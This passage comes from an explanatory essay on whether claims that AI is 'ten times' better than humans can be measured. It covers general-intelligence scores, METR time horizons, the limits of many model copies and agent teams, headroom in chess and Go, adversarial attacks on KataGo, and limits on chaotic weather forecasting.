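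Learning efficiency also has a limit, similar to the ceiling on the Legg-Hutter score. Learning a new rule from examples takes at least one example, so a machine can't be ten times as efficient as a person who needs only five. The possible gain is larger in subjects where people need years of practice.

Legg and Hutter's measure also gives faster learners higher scores, because an agent that is slow to work out its environment collects less reward. The measure doesn't account for how much computation the learning takes. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

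### No free lunch

People sometimes take the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready as proof that general intelligence is impossible. Roughly, the theorem holds that all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose that a program is given the sequence 1, 1, 1 and must predict whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If all sequences are equally likely, half of those that begin this way continue with a 1 and half with a 0. A program that predicts 1 is therefore right as often, on average, as one that predicts 0 or one that guesses at random.

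The conclusion depends on giving equal weight to worlds without any regularities. In such worlds experience is worthless, and people would do no better than machines. In our world, bread that was nourishing yesterday is usually nourishing today, so some methods of learning are better than others. Legg and Hutter defend their measure in the same way, since it doesn't weight environments equally. They grant that some other theorem might limit the score of agents that a computer can run, but they knew of none.

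The theorem rules out a system that is better than people at every logically possible problem, but it allows one that is better at every problem people actually face, because human abilities come from exploiting regularities that a machine could also exploit.

### The case against a single scale

Some philosophers reject the search for one number. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who criticised the assumption that AI progresses along a line from narrow systems to human level to superintelligence. Schneider calls today's chatbots "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern strange intelligence, in contrast to the familiar mix of strengths and weaknesses in a typical human.

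Their main argument is that a single score for intelligence depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose someone divides all thinking into types of task, measures a system on each, and combines the results by a formula. The formula might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different answer.

The same test results can make a machine seem much more or much less capable than a person, depending on how we combine them. Suppose people score 100 on written work and 100 on practical work, while a machine scores 1,000 and 10. If we average the two scores, the machine gets 505 and is about five times as capable as a person. If we multiply them and take the square root, it gets 100 and is equally capable. If we judge by the weakest skill alone, it gets 10 and is a tenth as capable.

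Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and their plans fail almost everywhere in the universe except on Earth's surface. A list of tasks on which humans do well was therefore probably written by humans. Apes arguably have general intelligence too, but nobody proposes "ape-level" as the threshold.

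Their argument also applies to sceptics, because a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that an AI lacks broad abilities any more than a high IQ score shows that it has them. Image classifiers, for example, can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture that no person would notice. Some experiments suggest that the classifiers are responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, although critics have taken these mistakes to show that they understand nothing. Humans are fooled by optical illusions, and those mistakes might look just as foolish to a creature with different eyes.

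*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a related mathematical argument that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and how much time and computing power the system may use. Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in how often tasks come up can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI.

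That second result is only a limited problem for comparisons of average performance. If scores run from 0 to 1, shifting 1 per cent of the weight from some tasks to others can't change the average by more than 0.01, so only a system just above the threshold could fall below it. Majumdar's first point is harder to answer, and it applies equally to "ten times better than a human".

Bakshi goes further and lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, none of which, he says, reduces to another. Even if he is right, a single number might still describe general intelligence. Running requires both strong legs and healthy lungs, for example, but we can still measure a runner's performance in a race by time alone.

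### Correlations across people and models

The best evidence that general intelligence is one quantity is that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, including tests with little obvious in common. Psychologists have found this for over a century, and they call whatever lies behind the pattern the general factor, or *g*. If ten tests all have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, one factor accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in scores. With correlations of 0.8, it accounts for 82 per cent.

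AI models show some of the same pattern. Hernández-Orallo's sequence test and the Epoch index use very different questions but rank models in a broadly similar order. If AI abilities were unrelated, skill at continuing sequences would be a poor predictor of performance on a broad collection of benchmarks. But Zhou and colleagues found that larger models and training in lengthy reasoning produced different gains, which suggests at least two directions of improvement.

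Correlations like these can also have an ordinary cause. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. A sample that mixes small, old models with large, new ones will show strong correlations between almost any two benchmarks, because developers have been adding computing power and data of every kind at the same time. A better test would compare models of similar size and age that were trained differently.

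A general factor also describes differences within a particular population and may not extend beyond it. Legg and Hutter made this point about IQ tests. A person who can complete number sequences and verbal analogies can usually do much else, but a programmer could combine separate algorithms for each type of question into a machine that got a respectable IQ score and was nearly useless at anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the factor reflects anything unified even in humans. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have a number of more specific abilities, and they see no reason to group recognising objects in a cluttered room with solving word puzzles.

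Like IQ scores, scores on the general factor have no true zero, so they can't show that one mind has ten times the general intelligence of another.

### The jagged profile of current systems

Recent results make the general factor look like a poor guide to what a particular AI can do. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that would be exceptional for any person. AI systems have constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. One project used AI to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These runs were expensive and show what the systems can do at their best, not what they do reliably.

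The same researchers say that today's models are clearly weak at robust planning, tasks that involve very long documents or histories, and continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. An office worker does all three routinely, if imperfectly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes to the list of things that are hard for AI and easy for people.

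A system's weaknesses matter more in some jobs than in others. A mathematician who only wants one proof can ignore a system's poor memory, but a company that wants to replace an employee for a year can't, because the employee would learn how the company works and the system might not. A multiple based on the system's strengths would therefore be a bad estimate of what the company would gain.

It's an open question whether the low points will disappear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI systems as long as the two kinds of mind have different designs. Genewein and colleagues regard continual learning and planning as active areas of research. They think the current approach might reach superintelligence, but they can't rule out a fundamental flaw in it. A weakness in 2026 is some evidence of a lasting difference, but developers have strong commercial reasons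 to work on the tasks where systems are worst.

### Better on every task that matters

If a system beats a person on every task on a list, it comes out ahead under any set of weights, so we can compare the two without agreeing on weights or reducing each to a single number. Likewise, if the system produces at least ten times as much as the person on every task, every weighted average of its output is at least ten times hers.

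Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other forever once their actions diverge. An AI system therefore cannot be better than a human at every possible task, so the claim has to be about the tasks that matter.

Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI avoids a single score by requiring superhuman performance on "virtually all" tasks of human interest. But "virtually all" brings back some of the problem with weights, because the number of exceptions depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. If a system fails only at manual work, that counts as one exception in a list of a hundred occupations where manual work has a single entry, but it might count as thirty if carpentry, surgery, plumbing and so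 on are listed separately.

For many purposes, the list of tasks can be short, and the people who need it can write it themselves. A law firm can list the tasks its associates perform and check whether a system does every one of them better. It could also test whether the system is ten times better at those tasks, wherever they have a natural unit such as hours or errors. These tests wouldn't measure the system's general intelligence, which the firm doesn't need to know.

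## Counting speed, copies and task length

Speed, number of copies and task length all have a true zero, so one system can be exactly ten times another on any of them. Many of the large multiples that people quote for AI come from these three quantities. The arithmetic is sound, but each multiple leaves a lot out. For example, a system can write a hundred times faster than a person and still take as long to finish the job.

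### Speed per word and speed per task

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a large model served online, it writes 4,500 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute and type at about 40, so the model writes 30 times as fast as a person talks and over 100 times as fast as a person types.

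The gap in reading is wider. At 240 words a minute, an adult needs more than six hours to read a 90,000-word novel. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models can take in several books in seconds. Reading three such novels in ten seconds would be nearly 7,000 times the human rate.

These rates are a poor guide to how long a task takes, because many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If the model above writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, the user waits 205 seconds for 375 words, or 110 words a minute, which is slower than normal speech.

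Tasks that involve other software show the difference more clearly. In OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, a model has to look at the screen, choose an action and wait for the program to respond before looking again. A faster model doesn't shorten that wait. When it announced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. These times were simulated. If a user could spot failures at once and rerun those tasks with the same chance of success, Astra would need 55 minutes per completed task and Sol 114, which makes Astra about twice as fast by this measure.

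Raw speed matters most when a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought (CoT). The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without CoT, Astra correctly answers half of the questions that take people a certain time, probably 15 to 40 minutes but possibly as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. If Astra answers a 20-minute question in two seconds, it is 600 times faster than a person, although it is wrong half the time. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the test questions.

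Speed also helps little if the system does the wrong job. The blogger Zvi complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. A user who has to explain the job three times may lose most of the time the model saved.

### From computing power to a number of workers

The number of copies that an operator can run at once depends on the available computing power and on how much each copy needs:

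N = (C × u) / (F × r)

Here C is the number of operations the chips can perform each second, u is the share of that capacity the operator uses, F is the number of operations per token, and r is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. For a typical language model, F is about twice the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

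Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and its operator uses 10 per cent of this capacity. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. The data centre can then produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies at 50 tokens a second each. These are round numbers for illustration, and the calculation leaves out the memory that each copy needs to keep track of its work, which can greatly reduce the number of copies when documents are long.

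The number of employees that a million copies can replace depends on how many tokens the model needs to do their work. Suppose it needs a million tokens, including reasoning and failed attempts, to do what a professional does in an hour. The data centre then does 180,000 hours of professional work every hour. It runs for 168 hours a week and an employee works 40, so it replaces about 756,000 full-time employees. At ten million tokens per hour of work, it replaces only about 76,000, and at 100,000 tokens, about 7.6 million. It replaces no employees in work that the model can't do at all.

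Estimates of future AI populations also depend on uncertain assumptions about growth. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year for a decade, operators could run more instances than there are people for every instance they can run today. Their more cautious estimate assumes that the computing cost of a fixed job falls by three-quarters each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. However, they warn that more capable models may need much more computing power per copy, and that developers may use a large part of the new capacity for research.

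MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This is a ratio of growth rates, not of amounts of work. If human labour grew by 4 per cent a year and AI labour grew 500 times faster, AI labour would grow by 2,000 per cent, or 21-fold, each year. AI labour equal to that of 1,000 researchers would then match that of more than nine million after three years. The calculation adds up thinking as if it were hours of digging, so it matters whether a million copies can do anything that one can't.

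### Copies share their mistakes

Genewein and colleagues accept that running more instances of a model doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, but they think large organisations of instances could be far more capable collectively. If millions or billions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster than today, they find it hard to argue against calling the result a superintelligence. This is the same idea as Bostrom's collective superintelligence, described in the first section.

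Such groups would have some advantages over human organisations. The copies could share what they learn directly, without teaching each other in words. A company's AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. But human groups benefit from diversity, because specialists know different things and make different mistakes. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can benefit in this way.

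Statistics puts a limit on one kind of gain. Suppose that many copies estimate the cost of a bridge, and that an engineer averages their answers. If each estimate has an error variance (the average squared error) of σ<sup>2</sup>, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ<sup>2</sup> × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the copies' errors are independent, the correlation ρ is zero and 100 copies cut the variance to a hundredth. But the copies learned from the same data, so they may all be wrong about the price of steel. With a correlation of 0.5, two copies reduce the variance to 75 per cent of its original value, ten reduce it to 55 per cent, and an unlimited number can't get it below 50 per cent. An unlimited number of copies would then be only as accurate as two independent estimators, and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, would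 fall by only 29 per cent. Even an unlimited number could cut the typical error to a tenth only if the correlation were 0.01 or less.

Copies are much more useful when someone can check their answers and keep the best one. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent with 100 copies and 99 per cent with 500. Shared weaknesses limit this method too. If half of the problems need an idea that no copy will ever have, the group can't solve more than half of them.

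### Experiments with groups of agents

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of extra copies runs out by testing teams of 1 to 30 agents, meaning models that act as separate workers. The Ringelmann effect is named after Max Ringelmann, who found over a century ago that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. The agents answered each question independently, then revised their answers twice after seeing what the others had written.

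The researchers expressed the variety of each team's answers as a number of effective agents. For debating teams, the ceiling was about 1.2 effective agents on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on GSM-Hard, a set of numerical word problems. When agents on GSM-Hard reviewed only their own answers, a team of 30 had about six effective agents. Discussion made the agents agree more but didn't make their teams more accurate than teams that didn't discuss.

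Much of the apparent benefit of debate comes from agents reconsidering their answers. In a control condition, agents saw irrelevant answers to other questions instead of other agents' answers, and on the word problems they improved about as much as agents that reviewed their own work. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and real debate differed from this by at most 3 points. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on performance.

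Thirty agents that all give the correct answer have no variety either, so agreement isn't always a fault. But the researchers also checked whether the agents were right or wrong on the same questions, and found a ceiling on that measure too. Most of their experiments used small models, so the exact ceilings may not apply to the best current systems.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on longer tasks, such as web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. It tested 260 set-ups, each with the same total computing power. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. On web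 browsing, teams whose members could talk freely scored 9.2 per cent higher than a single agent.

Teams lose mainly because their members have to compress what they know into messages and because errors spread from one stage of the work to the next. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams of agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose coordinator checked the work. Extra agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the researchers' statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. An operator who added computing power with each new agent might get better results, since in these experiments each member of a larger team had less of it.

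Software managers have known about a similar problem since the 1970s, when Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. If every worker talks to every other, ten workers form 45 pairs and 100 workers form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes restricting which agents talk to each other, which keeps some of the benefits of specialisation with less communication. For example, if one of 100 agents coordinates the rest, they need only 99 connections.

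### Better equipment or better thinking

Some critics argue that speed, memory, copies and instant sharing of knowledge are only resources, so a superintelligence of this kind would be better equipped than people but not better at thinking. They say a truly superior intelligence would have to do something people couldn't do even with unlimited time, and they can't see what that would be. They add that, given enough time, experts can explain anything to a motivated learner, so no discovery should be permanently beyond human understanding.

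The problem with this argument is that it allows unlimited time. A person with enough time, pencils and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, so by this standard no program could count as a superior thinker. But someone who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 6,300 years to produce one token from the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier. An explanation that took that long to follow would be beyond human understanding in practice.

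AI can also improve through better methods, not just better equipment. Genewein and colleagues note that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every serious problem, including chess. Most progress has come from better ways of deciding which possibilities to explore. An AI system could therefore have better methods than people as well as more resources. The critics are right, though, that running many times faster or in many copies is not evidence of better methods.

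### How METR measures task length

Task length seems to come closer to measuring ability, because longer tasks are usually harder. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, California, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers start by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They define a task's length as the geometric mean time of the people who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks.

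Next, METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where t is the human time, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. This is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. It may finish in ten minutes a task that takes a person four hours.

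Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives this series from METR's measurements:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, then 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

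The latest values are very uncertain. As Lee notes, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold difference. To find a model's horizon, researchers need some tasks that it usually fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest METR had. METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

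In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities in AI research and development as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, but its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

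### The half-life model

A 50 per cent chance of success is too low for most jobs, so METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In the original study, 80 per cent horizons were about five times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. The gap is larger for some later models. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's original estimate at 80 per cent was 27 minutes, about an eleventh as long.

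Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of a certain length, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life:

P(success) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

The half-life, h, is also the 50 per cent horizon. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 1 per cent a minute, the horizon is 69 minutes, and if it is 0.1 per cent, about 690 minutes. On this model, cutting the failure rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer, and the system doesn't have to learn any new kind of skill.

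If the failure rate is constant, the chance of success is 80 per cent at 0.32 times the half-life, so the 50 per cent horizon should be about three times the 80 per cent horizon. METR measured larger ratios, of about 5 and 11. One likely reason is that an AI model's failure rate varies between tasks. If its half-life is 10 minutes on half the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall at about 7 minutes and 50 per cent of the time at 49 minutes, a ratio of nearly seven. A constant failure rate may therefore describe one type of work reasonably well, but it doesn't fit a mixture of tasks that are easy and hard for the model.

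### What a tenfold horizon means

A tenfold longer horizon doesn't make a model ten times as reliable on a given task. If a model completes a task half the time and its horizon then grows tenfold, its chance of success on that task rises to 93 per cent under the half-life model. The chance rises to 88 per cent if METR's curve keeps the steepness implied by a fivefold gap, and to only 79 per cent if it has the steepness of Claude Opus 4.5's curve. Across these estimates, the model's failures on the task fall by a factor of 2.4 to 7.5.

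The same multiple can also represent very different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

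Length also matters less when someone can divide the task. Under the half-life model, a system with a one-hour horizon has about a 0.1 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour task in one attempt. But if the task splits into ten separate hours of work, and a checker can tell which parts are right, the system needs an average of two attempts at each part, or about 20 in total. On such work, a better checker could help more than a longer horizon.

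We also can't simply divide a model's horizon by a human one. METR's task lengths come from people who succeeded, so we would also need to know how often people fail as tasks get longer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* judged that models' success rates now fall with task length about as gradually as those of METR's human testers. If the two curves are almost parallel, they may cross only at an extremely long task length, and a small change in either curve can move that point a long way. A horizon defined by that point would be useless for measuring how many times better than a human a model is.

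The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that programs score the results, no task requires working with other agents, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for mistakes. He also considers the group of human testers too small and unrepresentative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. This is good evidence against assuming that a 12-hour horizon means AI can replace an employee for 12 hours, but METR's measurements can still show which models are better at well-defined software tasks.

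A longer horizon may also cost more than it is worth. METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a highly optimised entry, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. An AI was the better buy only for budgets below its horizon. The best model's total gain was about 1.5 per cent, while $10,000 of human work would buy 4 per cent at METR's estimated rate.

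## How much room tasks leave above human performance

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Some tasks have none. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can beat her. No person or machine can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. A system can be ten times better than people at a task only if the task has that much headroom, and extra computing power doesn't add any.

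The amount of room also depends on how we score the task. A system could miss a tenth as many faulty clauses as the lawyer who catches 95 per cent of them, but it could not catch ten times as many.

### Chess and Go

Board games are the clearest evidence that human performance is not a natural ceiling. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one (Tseng, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). A year later it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to none. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess the same way. In a thousand games against Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

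Today's chess programs are stronger still, but it's hard to say how much better they are than people. RamaChess' *What is Stockfish 18 Elo?* (2026) gives Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating as 2,882 and puts Stockfish 18 more than 1,200 points above him. CCRL (2026), a group of testers who play chess programs against each other, rated the slightly older Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in fast games in May 2026, which is 910 points above Carlsen's peak. Ignoring draws, a 910-point gap means odds of about 190 to 1 in the program's favor, while a 1,200-point gap means odds of 1,000 to 1.

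Neither gap is a real measurement, because Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's comes from games against other programs, so the two aren't on the same scale. Ratings also vary between lists of programs. CCRL rates Stockfish 18 at 4,103 in Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. That is 311 points above the rating for Stockfish 17.1 in ordinary fast chess, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the newer version and how much from the different game and opponents.

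Chess also has a ceiling. Most experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect program couldn't beat a player who never made a losing mistake, and its rating advantage over very strong players would be limited.

Go offers a more direct measure of the gap, because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son Min-ho's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but that three stones would give him the advantage. Shin resigned the first game when he was 28.8 points behind. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’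 beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

A Go board has 361 points, so the handicap was worth about 5 per cent of the board. Without it, Shin expected to lose. A small advantage in playing quality can thus produce an enormous advantage in games won. KataGo may not have much room left to improve. According to an old saying among Go players, a top professional would need a handicap of about three stones against a perfect opponent.

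The match is weak evidence about the exact size of the gap. The Korea Times reported that some analysts had suggested a human might need six stones, and Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of consistently winning with two. A player with a 30 per cent chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three 22 per cent of the time. The conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he thought, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

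Shin had also spent months studying KataGo. Park Jung-sang, a professional player who commented on the match, thought that even a three-stone handicap would have been too small if people hadn't spent the past decade training with AI. The human baseline rises when people can learn from the machine, but in Go it hasn't risen enough to make games without a handicap competitive.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

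KataGo can also lose without any handicap to opponents much weaker than Shin. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a program, called an adversary, trained solely to beat KataGo. In its main strategy, the cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the attack and beat KataGo with it in 2022. He beat several superhuman programs this way without a computer's help.

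The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 continuations, or "visits", before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. More search didn't reliably stop the adversary, which could win even when KataGo used ten million visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. Both defences worked well against attacks the program had already seen. The original adversary never won against KataGo after the first, and the program from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its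 games against earlier adversaries. But newly trained adversaries could still beat both:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained from an early adversary | 512 | 81% |
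| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training the adversary that uses this attack took only 6 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The third defence was to use a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network resembles those used to recognise images, and the researchers suspected that it relied too much on local details. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more easily, but a new adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games, Scientific American reported.

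The defences made attacks harder. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that the adversary with an 81 per cent win rate in the table won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports that the adversary that beat the December 2023 network 65 per cent of the time won 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. Using much more search therefore gives some protection, though not against every attack.

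The most likely remaining explanation is the way these programs learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly. A different kind of weakness may have a similar cause. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a puzzle in which Black saves a group by first letting White capture some of its stones. At one point in the solution, a neural network rated White's position 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. A program that searched for an exact proof solved the puzzle. The network may have seen too few examples of this rare pattern in training.

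These results also show that a single rating can't always describe a player's strength. KataGo beats any human in normal play and the adversary beats KataGo, but people beat the adversary easily. Elo ratings give each player one number, so they can't represent this loop. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that his team had started to say "typically superhuman" rather than "superhuman". A multiple based on ordinary games would badly mislead someone who expects opponents to look for weaknesses.

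### Ten times the precision does not give ten times the forecast

Forecasts of chaotic systems have a different kind of limit. A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by δ<sub>0</sub> and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the useful length of the forecast is

T = τ × ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>)

where τ is the time in which errors grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Measurements ten times as precise make δ<sub>0</sub> a tenth as large, which adds τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ, to the forecast. The gain is the same whether the forecast was short or long to begin with.

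Suppose τ is two days, the first temperature reading is wrong by 0.01 degrees, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by one degree. The forecast then lasts 9.2 days. A thermometer ten times as precise extends it to 13.8 days, only 1.5 times as long. A forecast ten times as long, 92 days, would need a thermometer 10<sup>18</sup> times as precise as the first.

The atmosphere may limit prediction even more. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so an error in a small gust soon affects a thunderstorm and later a whole weather system. Measuring the air at half the previous scale delays the spread of errors, but each halving adds a shorter delay than the one before. In a standard theory of turbulence, each delay is about 63 per cent as long as the last, so together they can't exceed 2.7 times the first, no matter how fine the measurements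 get.

Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather outside the tropics is about two weeks. In their simulations, cutting today's errors in the starting conditions to a tenth extended useful forecasts by up to five days. The two-week limit is an estimate based on models of the atmosphere, so it could be wrong.

AI has greatly improved weather forecasts without clearly breaking this limit. GenCast, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2024, forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97 per cent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. It generates a forecast in about eight minutes on a single chip, while the conventional system takes hours on a supercomputer. Although GenCast is much faster, it extends the useful range of forecasts only slightly.

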